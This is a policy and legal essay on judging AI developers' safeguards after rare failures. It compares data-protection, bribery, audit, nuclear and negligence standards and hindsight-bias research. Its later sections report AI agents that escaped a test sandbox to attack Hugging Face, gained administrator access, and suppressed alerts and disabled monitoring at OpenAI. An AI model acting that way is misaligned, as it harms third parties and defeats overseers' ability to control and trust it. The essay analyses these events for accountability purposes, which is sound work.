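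The standard of measured effectiveness applies only partly to AI developers. A developer can measure how often its filters miss known kinds of dangerous request, and a regulator can fault it for not doing so. But the developer usually can't precisely measure an overall failure rate as low as one in a billion. The criticism of AliExpress's single measure suggests a more practical check, which is that after a harmful output the developer should test similar requests as well as the exact one that got through. If it tries 100 randomly chosen rewordings after the fix and none gets through, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such rewordings still would.

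It is harder for a regulator to judge whether a company learns from its failures when there has been only one. Meta had four annual assessments in which it could have noticed that a risk was not going away, and AliExpress had a long list of products it had already identified as illegal. A developer whose model has just produced its first severely harmful output may have no such history. The regulator would have to look for earlier warnings, such as a tester's report of the same weakness or a milder failure with the same cause. If there were none, it could still judge how quickly the developer responded to the failure.

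These cases also do not show how the Commission would weigh a harm that is extremely severe but extremely improbable. Article 34 requires companies to consider both severity and probability, but scams and unsafe products were common enough that the Commission did not have to weigh one against the other. It also had evidence from outcomes that the gaps in the companies' procedures mattered. After a very rare failure, a developer could admit to the same kind of gap but argue that it had made no practical difference, and a regulator could not refute that with test purchases.

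An AI developer might also replace its model several times during an investigation. The Commission fined Temu 19 months after opening formal proceedings, and AliExpress after 28 months. The duty to keep documents supporting a risk assessment for three years would help, but it may not cover the old model, its filters and their settings. To test the system as it was on the day of the failure, a regulator would need to order the developer to preserve all of these almost immediately.

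## Do courts and other regulators treat a failure as proof of inadequate safeguards?

Courts and regulators in other fields have dealt with this question for much longer than the European Commission has. None of the six sets of rules below treats a failure as conclusive proof that the safeguards were inadequate. They differ in how much weight they give a failure and in who has to prove what.

| Field | What a failure proves about the safeguards | Who has to prove what |
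|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | Not enough to show that security was inappropriate | In a claim for compensation, the organisation must prove that its security was appropriate |
| UK bribery and fraud offences | Nothing for certain, but the company is guilty unless it has a defence | The prosecutor proves the crime, and the company proves that its procedures were good enough |
| US sentencing of companies | Not necessarily that the compliance programme was ineffective | The company, if it wants a lower fine |
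| US audits of financial controls | Only what the error reveals about the controls | Managers assess the controls, and the auditor needs evidence for an opinion |
| US nuclear inspections | Nothing, until the regulator traces it to poor performance by the operator | The regulator |
| Negligence | Usually nothing, but some accidents allow a court to infer carelessness | The injured person |

### Data breaches

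In July 2019, the media reported that hackers had broken into the computer system of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that personal data from it was on the internet. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred sued. One of them, known in the case as VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared someone would misuse her data.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to protect personal data with "appropriate" technical and organisational measures. A court in Sofia dismissed VB's claim, partly because she had not proved that the agency had neglected its security. When she appealed, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether the breach itself showed that the measures were inappropriate.

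In *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), the CJEU held that a data breach does not by itself prove that an organisation's security measures were inadequate. The GDPR requires "a level of security appropriate to the risk", which the Court took to mean that organisations must manage the risk of a breach, not eliminate it. The Court added that a duty to show that measures were appropriate would make no sense if organisations had to prevent every breach. *A Closer Look at the GDPR's Security Requirements* (2024) describes this as the first judgment specifically about the GDPR's security requirements.

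But the Court also held that an organisation sued for compensation has to prove that its security was appropriate. It reasoned that the right to compensation would otherwise lose much of its effect. The Advocate General, who advises the Court before it rules, had taken a similar view. SCL's *Advocate General says that unlawful access to personal data by third parties* summarises that view as liability for presumed fault.

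An organisation can't meet this burden by describing what it intended to do. The national court must identify the risks, their likelihood and their severity, then decide whether the measures suited them, given the state of the art and the cost. It must examine what the measures were, how the organisation applied them and what effect they had in practice. The court may not need an expert's report if, for example, an independent public authority has recently reviewed the measures. If there is a favourable report, the court can't accept it automatically. Most of the first Digital Services Act audits would probably be weak evidence under this test, because the auditors gave no assurance on algorithms and often let the company set the standard.

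The agency had also argued that it could not be liable for an attack by outsiders. The Court held that an organisation is responsible if it made the attack possible by neglecting its duties, though it can avoid paying if it proves that the neglect did not cause the damage. Under a similar rule, an AI developer could not escape liability just because a user had tricked its model.

The burden of proof could easily decide a case about a very rare failure. If nobody can show whether a model fails once in 10⁷ requests or once in 10⁹, the side that has to prove the rate loses. Putting the burden on the developer gives it a reason to keep good logs, because gaps in them would count against it. But requiring the developer to prove a failure rate that no one can measure could be unfair. The GDPR avoids this problem because its test is whether the measures were appropriate, not how often they fail.

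The ruling on the burden of proof concerned compensation. In a separate case nine days earlier, the Court held that authorities can fine an organisation under the GDPR only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Unlike the GDPR, the Digital Services Act doesn't seem to have a general clause that makes companies responsible for demonstrating compliance, so the Commission would presumably have to prove that a platform's measures were inadequate before fining it for them.

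### Companies that fail to prevent a crime

Under section 7 of the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe to win business for it. The prosecutor does not have to show that senior managers knew. The company can defend itself by proving that, more likely than not, it had "adequate procedures" to prevent bribery.

This wording makes it easy to argue, circularly, that the procedures were inadequate because they did not prevent the bribe. The government's 2011 guidance rejects that reading and accepts that no set of procedures can prevent bribery at all times. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the Act in 2019 still thought the guidance should make clear that "adequate" means nothing stricter than reasonable in all the circumstances.

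Skansen Interiors, a refurbishment company with about 30 staff, relied on the defence in a jury trial in 2018. Its former managing director had paid £10,000 in bribes to win contracts worth about £6 million. A new chief executive discovered the payments, stopped another and reported the company to the police. Skansen argued that a small firm working locally did not need elaborate procedures. It had general policies on honest dealing, several people had to approve payments, and its contracts prohibited bribery. But it had no specific bribery policy and could not show that it had trained staff to avoid bribery.

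The jury convicted Skansen. Juries don't give reasons, so nobody can say which gap in the company's earlier procedures mattered most, but its prompt response evidently did not make up for those gaps. The judge imposed no penalty because Skansen had stopped trading and had no assets. The case gives other companies little guidance because it is a single jury verdict about a small company.

Parliament worded a newer offence differently. Since 1 September 2025, a large organisation has been liable if an employee or other associated person commits fraud to benefit it. The organisation has a defence if its procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances, or if it was reasonable to have none. The word "reasonable" avoids the circular argument, since people readily accept that a reasonable precaution can fail. The organisation still has to prove its defence, as under the Bribery Act.

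The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Effective Compliance and Ethics Program* (2010), a written rule for federal judges, allows a company to get credit for a programme that it reasonably designed, implemented and enforced to be generally effective in preventing and detecting crime. Failure to prevent the crime in question "does not necessarily mean that the program is not generally effective". The Commission had a very similar rule before it rewrote this part of the guidelines in 2004.

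A good programme helps a company less in the US than in the UK, because it reduces the fine after a conviction, while the British defences lead to an acquittal. The reduction is also rare: the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2022) found that only 11 of the 4,946 organisations sentenced over 30 years received credit for an effective programme. This doesn't mean that judges ignore the rule, because about 70% of the organisations had fewer than 50 employees and most had no programme. Prosecutors can also decline to charge companies with good programmes, which then never reach sentencing.

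### Grading the weakness instead of the harm

American rules on financial reporting and nuclear safety focus on the weakness in a safeguard and what it could have allowed. They largely do not address what a failure proves.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Under its auditing standard *AS 2201*, an auditor grades a weakness in a company's financial controls by how large an error it could allow and whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss it. The grade "does not depend on whether a misstatement actually has occurred". If such an error is reasonably possible and large enough to matter to investors, the company has a "material weakness", the most serious grade.

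Greater exposure counts against the company here. The auditor considers the total value of the transactions that the weakness affects and how many more the company expects. The auditor also considers whether controls depend on each other, whether several small weaknesses add up to a large one, and whether another control is precise enough to catch the error. The auditor doesn't need to calculate a numerical probability to make these judgments.

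Under the standard, a material error that the auditor discovers and the company's own controls would have missed is a sign of a material weakness. But a control can be effective without working every time. An auditor generally needs less evidence to conclude that a control is not working than to conclude that it is. If the company restricts the auditor's work, the auditor must decline to give an opinion or withdraw, so the company cannot get a clean opinion by withholding evidence.

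Anthropic's biological weapons filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and a later search found no clearly concerning misuse. That result would not lead an auditor following *AS 2201* to rate the weakness as less severe. The auditor would ask what roughly 50,000 people could have obtained in 133 million exchanges, and whether the models' training to refuse would have stopped them. This seems a better way to judge the safeguards than waiting to see whether anyone was hurt.

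The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does much the same with numbers. Under the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), it gives each finding a colour according to how much the weakness increased the chance of damage to the reactor core:

| Colour | Added frequency of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1,000,000 per year |
| White | From there up to 1 in 100,000 per year |
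| Yellow | From there up to 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 per year |

The limits are ten times stricter for weaknesses that could cause a large early release of radioactive material.

When a pump breaks at a nuclear plant, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) make a finding only if they can trace the failure to something the operator did badly, such as failing to write a proper maintenance procedure. The NRC also asks whether the operator could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. If the pump broke despite good performance, the NRC may need to change its rules, but it does not count the failure against the operator. When there is a finding, the NRC considers all the accidents that could have happened while the weakness existed, not just the event that revealed it (NRC, 2000).

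In November 2022, for example, staff at the V.C. Summer nuclear plant in South Carolina were testing one of its two emergency diesel generators, which supply power if the plant loses its normal supply. About six hours into the planned 24-hour test, they stopped because a cracked pipe was leaking fuel. The NRC's *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* report lists similar cracks in the generators' fuel systems in 2003, 2014 and 2020. Each time, the operator had replaced the broken part and watched for more leaks, but hadn't fixed the design or the maintenance practices that made the pipes vulnerable. The NRC criticized the operator for this long failure to learn, not for the latest crack.

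The NRC estimated that the generator could not have run for a full 24 hours at any time in the 162 days up to its repair. This added about 2.9 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage. Most of that increase came from scenarios in which a fire cut the plant's normal power and the second generator was also unavailable. The NRC therefore gave a preliminary grade of Yellow, although the pipe had failed in a test and there had been no accident.

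The operator then had 40 days to respond. In December 2023, the NRC (2023) finalized the finding as White, which means an added risk of no more than 1 in 100,000, about a third of the original estimate. The NRC had earlier recalculated the risk four times with different assumptions, and every result was above this limit. The grade changed even though the NRC had a detailed model of the plant and the operator's neglect of the pipes was the same in both assessments.

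An operator can still have problems after a White finding. The NRC's *2026 Reactor Actions* (2026) records another White finding at V.C. Summer, over maintenance of the turbine-driven emergency feedwater pump. The 2023 accident scenarios had also included trouble with that pump.

A regulator could grade an AI developer's lapse in the same way. The developer in the earlier example has three independent layers of defence, each of which misses 5% of dangerous requests. If one layer is off for ten days at a billion requests a day, the failure rate rises from 1 in 800 million requests to 1 in 40 million, and the expected number of failures over those days rises from 12.5 to 250. The regulator could judge the lapse by the 237.5 extra expected failures without having to find any of them. But the NRC can draw on records of how often pumps and generators fail, and AI regulators have nothing comparable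 for filters. The calculation would also be wrong if the layers shared a weakness.

### The cost of a precaution

In a negligence case, the injured person has to prove that the defendant did not take reasonable care. American courts and scholars often explain reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it left out a precaution for which

B < P × L

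B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and L is the loss if the accident happens. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) uses the example of a city that could pay someone $100,000 a year to operate a drawbridge through the winter, preventing a flood that would do $1,000,000 of damage. The city should hire the operator if the chance of a flood is above 10% a year. If the chance is 5%, the expected damage is $50,000, so leaving the bridge unattended is reasonable, even if a flood later occurs.

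Suppose that each severe output from an AI system causes $100,000 of harm on average. The adequate system in the running example produces 365 severe outputs a year, so an extra filter that halved that number would prevent about $18 million of harm a year. The developer would be negligent not to install the filter if it cost $10 million a year, but not if it cost $30 million. The inadequate system produces 36,500 severe outputs a year, so the same filter would prevent about $1.8 billion of harm a year and would be worth buying at either price.

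For a developer with a tenth of the traffic and the same failure rate, the filter would prevent only $1.8 million of harm, so the developer would not have to spend $10 million on it. A large developer therefore can't defend itself just by citing a tiny failure rate per request. If the filter's cost grows in proportion to traffic, the developer's size makes no difference.

The formula is much harder to use when nobody knows P. One observed failure is compatible with a very wide range of failure rates, and whether the filter is worthwhile might depend on which rate is the true one. The loss from a catastrophic misuse is also very uncertain. And the burden of a precaution has to include the useful answers that the filter would block by mistake, which a court may overlook because the affected users are not in the courtroom.

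### Accidents that suggest carelessness

Sometimes an injured person can't say what the defendant did wrong. In the English case Byrne v Boadle (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and hit a man in the street, who had no evidence of how it happened. The court held that barrels do not fall out of windows without some negligence, so the warehouse owner had to answer the claim.

Lawyers call this principle *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". It applies if the accident is of a kind that ordinarily doesn't happen without negligence, and if the evidence sufficiently rules out other causes, such as the conduct of the injured person or a third party. In most American states, a jury may then infer negligence but doesn't have to. The injured person still has the burden of proof, and the defendant can respond with evidence of its precautions.

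This principle can apply to systems that occasionally fail even when their makers are careful, because the inference requires only that careless people cause most such accidents.

Suppose ten AI developers have equal traffic. Nine have the adequate system from the running example, and each produces one severe output a day. The tenth has the inadequate system and produces 100. If one of the day's 109 victims, chosen at random, sues, there is a 92% chance that the developer being sued had inadequate safeguards. Inferring inadequate safeguards from the failure is therefore sound, even though every careful developer also fails daily. It would not be sound if inadequate systems were much rarer. For example, if only one developer in 200 had one, the chance would be about 33%.

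Unlike the court in this example, a regulator usually starts with a particular developer and learns that it has had a failure, which would soon be true of all ten. Similarly, if journalists published one harmful output from each company, nine of the ten would come from adequate systems. The inference from a failure to inadequate safeguards depends on how the case came to light, which is rarely random. People with a strong grievance or a sympathetic story are more likely to sue, and reporters pay more attention to famous companies.

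In AI cases, someone other than the developer may also have helped cause the failure. A user may have spent weeks trying to get past the safeguards, or a business customer may have removed some of them. A court would have to consider these possibilities before inferring that the developer was careless. The principle seems more useful for failures that take no special effort to provoke, such as a dangerous answer to an ordinary question, provided that careful developers seldom have such failures.

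### Judging a decision after it went wrong

All these rules depend on people being able to judge precautions fairly after an accident. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, makes this difficult.

Kamin and Rachlinski tested it with the drawbridge. They randomly divided 76 Stanford students into three groups, each of which heard about 30 minutes of recorded testimony with slides. One group acted as a planning committee and decided whether the city should hire the operator. A second group heard the same evidence about the risk, along with an account of a flood, and decided as jurors whether the city had been negligent not to hire the operator. The third group also acted as jurors, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. All three groups had to decide for the precaution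 if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year.

| Group | Favoured the precaution or found the city liable |
|---|---|
| Planning committee | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Jurors | 15 of 26 (58%) |
| Jurors with the warning | 14 of 25 (56%) |

Most jurors therefore condemned a decision that three quarters of the planners had made. The two groups of jurors together also gave significantly higher estimates of the chance of a flood than the planners did. The effect is probably real, but the experiment was small and the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between jurors and planners is about 11 to 54 percentage points.

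The evidence in this case supported the planners' judgment, although Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not happened yet. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen to the level of the new bridge. Even if it had flooded in all five of those years, the chance of a flood would have been below 10%.

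Some of the jurors' change of view could also be rational, because a flood in the bridge's first winter is some evidence that floods are likely. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the *Columbia Law Review*, argues that courts have not thought systematically about when an outcome is useful evidence of the earlier risk or of the quality of a decision, and so treat outcomes inconsistently. In the bridge case, the flood was only slight evidence, since one more bad year changes the record from five in 60 to six in 61, which is still just under 10%. The judge had also told the jurors to use only the information available when the city made its decision.

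The jurors' probability estimates may not explain their verdicts either. Among participants who decided the precaution was warranted, the average estimate was about 16% for planners and 18% for jurors. Kamin and Rachlinski concede that some people may have decided on liability first and then picked a probability above or below 10% to match. A regulator who asks experts for a probability after a disaster could also get estimates chosen to fit a conclusion the experts had already reached.

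Outcomes also affect judgments when everybody knows the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988) ran five experiments in which students rated other people's decisions about medical treatment or gambles. In one case, a surgeon chose to perform a heart operation that could relieve a patient's pain and extend his life but killed 8% of patients. The operation succeeded in some versions, and the patient died in others. The students knew everything the surgeon knew, yet they rated the decision better when the patient survived. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings.

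Baron and Hershey called this outcome bias. It differs from hindsight bias because the description stated the probability, so the students had no reason to change their minds about it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the first experiment in 2023 with 692 people online. Ratings after a success were about 0.8 standard deviations higher than after a failure, a larger difference than in the original. Giving a regulator an accurate failure rate would therefore not be enough to make it judge a developer fairly.

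Judges are also prone to hindsight bias, though not always. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) described a prisoner's lawsuit to 167 American federal magistrate judges and told them how the appeal had ended. The judges were then much more likely to say they would have predicted that result. But when the same researchers later asked roughly 900 judges whether police had enough evidence to justify a search, knowing what the search had found made little difference to their rulings, possibly because courts have detailed rules about searches. Rules made in advance might therefore also help people judge AI safeguards, but this comparison does not prove it.

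### Do any remedies work?

Psychologists have tried several ways to reduce hindsight bias, and Kamin and Rachlinski review the results up to 1995. Urging people to try harder, rewarding them for unbiased answers, and warning them about the bias all failed to help. Asking people to consider other outcomes reduced the bias but never eliminated it.

The warning in the drawbridge experiment was based on this last method, and it made almost no difference to the verdicts. But the mock jurors only had to think about other outcomes, whereas people in the successful studies had to state reasons why something else could have happened or list the facts that supported other outcomes. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect. The difference between the two groups of jurors was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 29-point reduction in liability to a 25-point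 increase.

Lawyers' arguments may reduce hindsight bias more than judges' instructions do. In a 1998 mock-trial study by Stallard and Worthington, the defence lawyer used the closing speech to tell jurors not to second-guess the defendant in hindsight, and this reduced the bias. A regulator could expect a well-funded developer to make that argument forcefully. It is harder to tell whether the argument makes the decision more accurate or just more favourable to the developer.

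Kamin and Rachlinski also discuss splitting a trial into stages, so that jurors decide on negligence before they hear about the outcome. This may be the only way to remove the bias completely. Studies suggest that trying liability separately from damages can reduce findings of liability. But jurors will normally guess that there was an accident, because otherwise there would be no trial. Kamin and Rachlinski therefore suggest a form that makes jurors write down alternative outcomes before they reach a verdict. They did not test the form, but it is closer to the methods that had worked.

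## How are failures by AI developers being judged so far?

The EU, California and the UK now regulate the safety systems of at least some AI developers. These rules are new, and many disputes over failures are lawsuits under older laws, so courts may decide what counts as adequate before regulators do.

| Rules | Who has duties | Standard for safeguards | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Systemic risks must be acceptable, by criteria the developer sets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
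| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, now including ChatGPT | Reasonable, proportionate and effective measures | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The developer's own published framework | $1 million per violation |
| UK Online Safety Act | Online services, including some chatbots | Proportionate measures, systems and processes | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher |

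### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, which in this law means large-scale harms arising from a model's most advanced capabilities. They must also report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The Commission can fine a developer only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a failure alone would not justify a fine.

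In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety and security chapter, the developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It divides each risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and explains which tiers it would accept. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests or safeguards are worse than it thinks. It may release a model or continue developing it only if it judges the risks acceptable. A developer can do all this without saying how many severe outputs per billion requests it would tolerate.

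After a serious incident, the developer has to send the AI Office a first report within a set number of days of learning that its model was involved: two for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It has to explain which outputs led to the harm and which safeguards failed, and report any related pattern in its monitoring data, including near misses. This would help a regulator tell a one-off failure from a recurring one, provided the developer looks hard for near misses.

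The developer must review its whole framework at least once a year, and sooner if an incident or near miss suggests that a model's risks are no longer acceptable. The review covers whether the framework is adequate and whether the developer has followed it. A serious failure can therefore trigger a review without being a breach.

### ChatGPT as a search engine

OpenAI also has duties for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives January 2027 as the deadline for complying, including a first assessment of systemic risks. A severely harmful output before then could be evidence of what OpenAI knew, but could not put the company in breach of Article 34 or 35.

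It is less clear which outputs the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the 159.1 million people in the EU who use ChatGPT's search function are only some of its users there, and that ordinary chat does not necessarily search the web. The designation does not appear to separate search from ordinary chat. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating chat as one of the "related systems" that OpenAI must assess under Article 34. If that argument fails, OpenAI could be accountable for dangerous instructions that ChatGPT found on a website but not for the same instructions generated without a search.

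The designation also lets approved outside researchers request OpenAI's data to study whether its mitigation measures are adequate, so the Commission does not have to rely only on the company and its auditor. People harmed by a chatbot may get less help from the Act. Peers notes that the courts have not yet settled whether individuals can sue a very large service for breaching the Act.

### SB 53 and the promises developers make

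Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes SB 53 as the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models (the most advanced ones). An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill "light-touch" and based on transparency. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law lists topics for the framework but doesn't set a required level of safety, so adequacy mostly depends on whether the developer did what it promised, which gives developers a reason to promise less.

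According to Recording Law's *California AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*, most of California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and developers have 24 hours to report incidents that pose imminent danger and 15 days to report other critical incidents. But the law did not require OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A loss of control counts as a critical incident only if someone is killed or injured. The law also covers models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

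xAI's challenge to another California law could also affect SB 53. The company argues that the law, which requires disclosures about AI training, violates its freedom of speech, and it has asked a federal appeals court to block the law after a lower court refused. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling for xAI could endanger SB 53 and similar laws in Illinois and New York.

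### Which chatbots the UK covers

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025), from the UK's online safety regulator, explains that the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- It is part of a service where users share content with each other.
- It searches more than one website or database.
- It can generate pornography.

As of December 2025, the Act did not cover chatbots that did none of these things, however dangerous their answers. The government was considering changes at the time.

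Services covered by the Act must assess the risk of illegal content and take measures proportionate to that risk and to the provider's size and capacity. A provider that takes the measures in Ofcom's codes of practice counts as having met the corresponding duty. This gives companies more certainty than they have in the EU or California, and a good defence if a rare failure still occurs. But Ofcom wrote the codes mainly with social media and search engines in mind.

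### California v. OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two main claims against OpenAI. The first is unfair competition, partly because OpenAI allegedly misled people about how safely it ran its tests. To prove that it misled people, the Attorney General would have to show that its safeguards were worse than it had said, which is easier than showing that they fell below some general standard. The second is that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, which in California requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with the public's rights,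 so the quality of the safeguards matters more directly.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta also wants each defendant to pay penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

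The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively to finish a task, yet tested them without the safeguards it puts on its public models. He says the test environment was flawed and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. It learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

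If these allegations are true, some are much more damaging than others. Removing safeguards for a test can be reasonable, because a developer needs to know what a model can do without them, but the test environment and monitoring then have to be very good. If OpenAI's staff saw that agents had escaped and carried on anyway, they accepted a known risk. If they didn't notice, the fault lies in the monitoring, and the court would have to decide how good a competent developer's monitoring would have been. If OpenAI learned of a long attack from its victim, that is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI's monitoring was not good enough.

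### Eighty incidents out of how many?

Bonta also argues that the attack was not isolated, calling it "only one of 80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in other incidents, agents affected a software repository and the Wikimedia Foundation, and took data from Australian government websites. Agents also gained administrator access to important systems at OpenAI.

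OpenAI's figure of 80 incidents comes without a total number of runs, so it does not give a rate. Anthropic's review of its own tests, described earlier, found three incidents in 141,006 runs. OpenAI's rate would be the same if its 80 incidents came from about 3.8 million runs. But three incidents are too few to estimate Anthropic's rate precisely, so any total from about 1.3 million to 18 million runs would be consistent with the two companies having the same rate. The companies may also count incidents differently, since an attack by hundreds of agents could be counted as one incident or hundreds.

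Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face depends more on when it learned of similar incidents than on how often they happened. Ten incidents that it knew about in June would count more against it than 70 that it discovered in August. According to the complaint, OpenAI and others identified similar attacks after the one on Hugging Face. Incidents that nobody had noticed by July could not have warned OpenAI, although they may be further evidence of poor monitoring.

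Later discoveries are more relevant to whether the court should order changes now. Bonta cites OpenAI's report from early October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and its later finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that California was targeting one company for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found, Boone reports. He also said OpenAI had published a technical report and an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards.

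Anthropic's incidents give the first point some support. If careful developers have the same problem, then having it is weaker evidence that OpenAI was careless. But OpenAI could also foresee a challenge that every major lab has identified. And common practice can be inadequate, which is why courts do not treat it as a complete defence to negligence. A comparison of safeguards, such as how quickly other labs notice when their agents escape, would help OpenAI most.

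Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and would not give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Other states have also asked for information, and a coalition of 15 states says the model operated without adequate safeguards or oversight (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

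### The earlier nonprofit suit

The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had already sued OpenAI on 29 September over the same attack. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the nonprofit's position that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's computer crime law, which prohibits knowingly accessing someone's systems without permission or causing others to do so. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

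The nonprofit also cites a California law, in force since January 2026, that bars developers from arguing in their defense that their AI caused the harm autonomously. Developers can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm.

In principle, this suit is about unauthorised access, regardless of how good OpenAI's safeguards were. But the word "knowingly" makes what the company knew relevant. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* summarises the allegation that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok without proper safeguards. If the nonprofit can prove that, it will also have proved much of Bonta's case.

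### Grok and the missing risk assessment

In January 2026, British and EU regulators opened proceedings against X after people used its Grok chatbot to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, including images of children. Grok is part of X, so the UK's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act apply.

According to *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Katten, Ofcom is examining whether X failed to assess the risk of illegal content before it introduced or changed the Grok feature. It is also examining X's measures against such content, its age checks and its regard for privacy. The Commission's proceedings, opened on 26 January, also cover whether X assessed the risks before launch, which Article 34 requires for a feature likely to have a critical impact.

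X could hardly argue that these were rare events. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the images that Grok had produced on X over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. At those rates, a random sample of ten images would almost certainly include a sexualised one, and a sample of about 600 would have a 95% chance of including one that appeared to show a child. Testers could not have sampled these images before launch, but they could have checked whether Grok would refuse to make them.

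A missing risk assessment is also much easier to prove than a high failure rate. The regulator needs to know when X launched the feature and whether a suitable assessment existed by then. It can find X in breach even if the feature proves harmless. In a similar investigation of Novi, which runs an AI companion service, Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether the company made a written assessment of whether children were likely to use the service.

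X has since introduced measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. This suggests X could have introduced them earlier, but not that they work well. Ofcom was still investigating what had gone wrong when Katten described the case.

### One person's conversations

Lawsuits over harm to a single user more closely resemble the problem of judging one harmful output among billions. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his months of conversations with ChatGPT. They argue that his death was a predictable result of how OpenAI designed the product, rather than a glitch or an edge case. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no safeguard ended the conversations.

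OpenAI answered that Raine had broken its terms by misusing ChatGPT, and that the company could not have foreseen this use. It also said that ChatGPT had told him to seek help more than 100 times.

The flags and the referrals both suggest that OpenAI's systems detected the danger, so the dispute is largely about what should have happened next. This kind of failure is also hard to call unforeseeable. By the estimate described earlier, chatbots mishandled about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2025. Deaths are far rarer, and it can be difficult to prove that a chatbot caused one, but a developer can foresee the risk without being able to predict which user will die. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, after Raine's death, that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, but this statement alone does not prove that the company knew it beforehand.

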